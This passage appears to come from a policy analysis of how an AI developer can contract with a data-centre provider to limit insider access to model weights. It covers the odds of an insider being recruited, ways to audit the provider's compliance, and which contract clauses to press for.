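| People with access | At least one recruit in a year | At least one in five years | At least two in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 78% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 0.02% |

The last column matters if the provider requires two people for every sensitive job, because a spy then has to recruit two people who work on the same job.

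The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and no public data would support a precise one. Giving everyone the same chance is also unrealistic, because a spy would prefer an engineer who can copy the weights to a technician who replaces fans, and would look for people with debts or grievances.

Cutting the group could make each remaining member a more attractive target, but the small group would be as risky as the large one only if each of its 20 members had a yearly chance of about 1.5 per cent, 15 times the original figure. That could happen if a state was determined to get one particular model, so the developer should spend some of the savings from a smaller group on better vetting and pay for its members.

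The other doubtful assumption is that recruits are independent of each other. A recruit can introduce a colleague, and a corrupt staffing agency can place several people at once. If recruits come in clusters, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate, but the chance of having two is higher. A two-person rule is therefore weaker than it appears from the last column, especially if both people come from the same agency.

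Recruitment is also only the first step in a theft, and someone who needs approval for every session may never get a good opportunity to copy the weights. The calculation doesn't cover ordinary criminals or people who act on their own. It is a reason to reduce the number of people with access, but it is a poor estimate of the risk at any actual site.

### Checking compliance

A signed clause is worth little if the developer cannot tell when the provider breaks it. Four kinds of check would catch different failures.

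**Test requests** show how the provider handles access in practice. The developer could create a harmless fault on a server that holds no real weights, open a support ticket, and note who asks for access, where they are and what they ask to see. It could refuse one request and ignore another, then confirm that nobody got in. If an escort takes part, the developer could ask them to explain a command before entering it. The contract should permit such tests without advance notice, but a few of the provider's security managers should know about them so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

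An assessor should also test physical access to the building, for example by sending a substitute technician at 3 a.m. whose name is not on the list. If the guard admits the technician because the staffing agency's name is familiar, the flow-down clause has failed.

**Matching records** is cheaper and can run continuously. Suppose that in one month the developer approves 240 sessions, the provider's log shows 243, and its repair records show 251 completed jobs. The provider has to explain the three sessions that had no approval. Eight jobs had no logged session. Six were cable replacements that needed no login, but two changed software settings, so somebody used a route the log does not cover. Those two jobs may be the month's most important finding, and the developer would have missed them if it had looked only for unapproved sessions.

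This method depends on independent records. An insider who controls the provider's logging system could delete a session from the log, but could not delete the developer's copy or its list of approvals. The developer should also compare the repair records with the door log and with recordings from its own cameras. DISA's rules for departing customers require providers to make relevant audit logs available, but the developer in Ohio needs its logs immediately, while it can still stop a theft.

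**Assessors whom the customer chooses** can investigate what is unclear from the records. The developer should pay them and let them select the sessions to examine. An assessor who examines 30 sessions at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if one session in ten breaks the rules, but only a 26 per cent chance if one in a hundred does. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a routine practice, such as Microsoft's hundreds of escorted sessions a month, but unlikely to catch a single dishonest engineer.

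Financial firms have some precedent for these powers. SIFMA cites European guidelines under which banks' contracts for critical services must give full access to the provider's premises, systems, staff and external auditors. An AI developer has no such rule, so it has to negotiate for the same access.

**Interviews with subcontractors' staff** can reveal what managers do not know or would rather not mention. The most informative source on Microsoft's arrangement was an escort who worked for a subcontractor. An assessor could ask the workers in Ohio:

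- Who decides what you type?
- What do you do when you don't understand a command?
- When did you last refuse a request, and what happened?
- Who replaces you when you are ill?

The assessor should interview workers without their managers present, and the contract should forbid the provider and its subcontractors from punishing workers for their answers. Interviews are much better at finding honest people who are following a bad procedure than at exposing a competent spy, who will lie.

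### Bargaining

The developer has the most leverage before it signs, because afterwards it will adapt its software to the site's chips, move its data there and plan its next models around the lease. SIFMA warns that the right to terminate is hard to use for a bank that has invested heavily in moving to a cloud service or would need a long time to leave. A developer halfway through a training run would be in much the same position.

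The customer should therefore require the provider to fulfil some of its duties before the customer moves in. For example, the customer could refuse to put any weights on the site, or to pay the full rent, until the provider has delivered the register and passed a test request. A provider that needs a long lease to finance the site has good reason to agree. A provider may not agree if several other developers want the same chips.

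These are the main costs to the provider and its probable answers:

| Clause | Main cost to the provider | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Register of roles | Keeping it current | Yes to roles and numbers, no to names |
| No permanent access | A few minutes per repair | Yes |
| Customer approval | Repairs wait for the customer | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Screening | Checks and slower hiring | Yes to its own checks, no to letting the customer decide who passes |
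| Location | Night shifts and duplicate experts | Yes at a dedicated site, for a higher price |
| Escorting | Little, if it uses no escorts | Yes to disclosure, less readily to a ban |
| Flow-down | Reopening other contracts | Yes for new subcontracts, no for large equipment makers |
| Logs | Removing other customers' data and security secrets | Yes for machines that only this customer uses |
| Incident notice | Reporting false alarms | Only after it confirms a breach |
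| Audit | Staff time and visitors on site | One visit a year, with notice |
| Remedies | Potentially large payments | Small fixed sums, with a cap |

Customer approval can be expensive for both sides. Suppose a fault stops a training run on 50,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. Every 15 minutes spent waiting for approval wastes $25,000 of computing time. The developer would need its own approvers on duty day and night, and the provider would fairly ask that the wait not count against its reliability commitments. An emergency exception is reasonable if the provider reports each use within minutes and the exception covers only listed events, such as a fire or cooling failure, so that the provider can't treat every urgent repair as an emergency.

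Reducing 300 people to 20 would be the hardest demand to meet. A group of 20 can keep about four people on shift around the clock, with little spare cover. If a fault needs an expert who is not on shift, the repair has to wait. The provider could keep more people on site if the extra staff did only work that cannot affect the weights, such as repairing pumps outside the server hall. For work on the servers, the developer may have to accept 40 or 50 people, or pay for chips that sit idle awaiting repair.

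A provider will probably refuse to let one customer veto its subcontractors. SIFMA acknowledges that cloud companies choose subcontractors for all their customers and may resist such vetoes. It suggests long advance notice, help with investigating the new firm and a right to leave without penalty. A more practical option is for the developer in Ohio to ask for the right to keep the new firm's workers out of its own site while the provider uses them elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests that if the provider does not want to identify its suppliers, a third party acceptable to both sides could give the assurance instead.

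The provider will probably also refuse unlimited liability for stolen weights, since a single theft could cost more than the lease is worth. Fixed payments for smaller breaches are easier to get and probably more useful, because they give the provider a reason to correct bad habits before they lead to a theft. An American court may refuse to enforce a payment far above any plausible loss, so the developer should base the amount on a real expense, such as the cost of investigating an unapproved session.

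If the developer has to concede some terms, it should keep the register, the disclosure of escorting, the logs and the right to choose which sessions to examine. These are relatively easy for the provider to grant, and without them the developer cannot tell whether the provider is keeping its other promises. A provider may have good reasons to resist night shifts or unlimited damages, but it has much less reason to hide which countries its engineers work from. If the developer cannot get an answer on that, it should keep its most valuable weights off the site.
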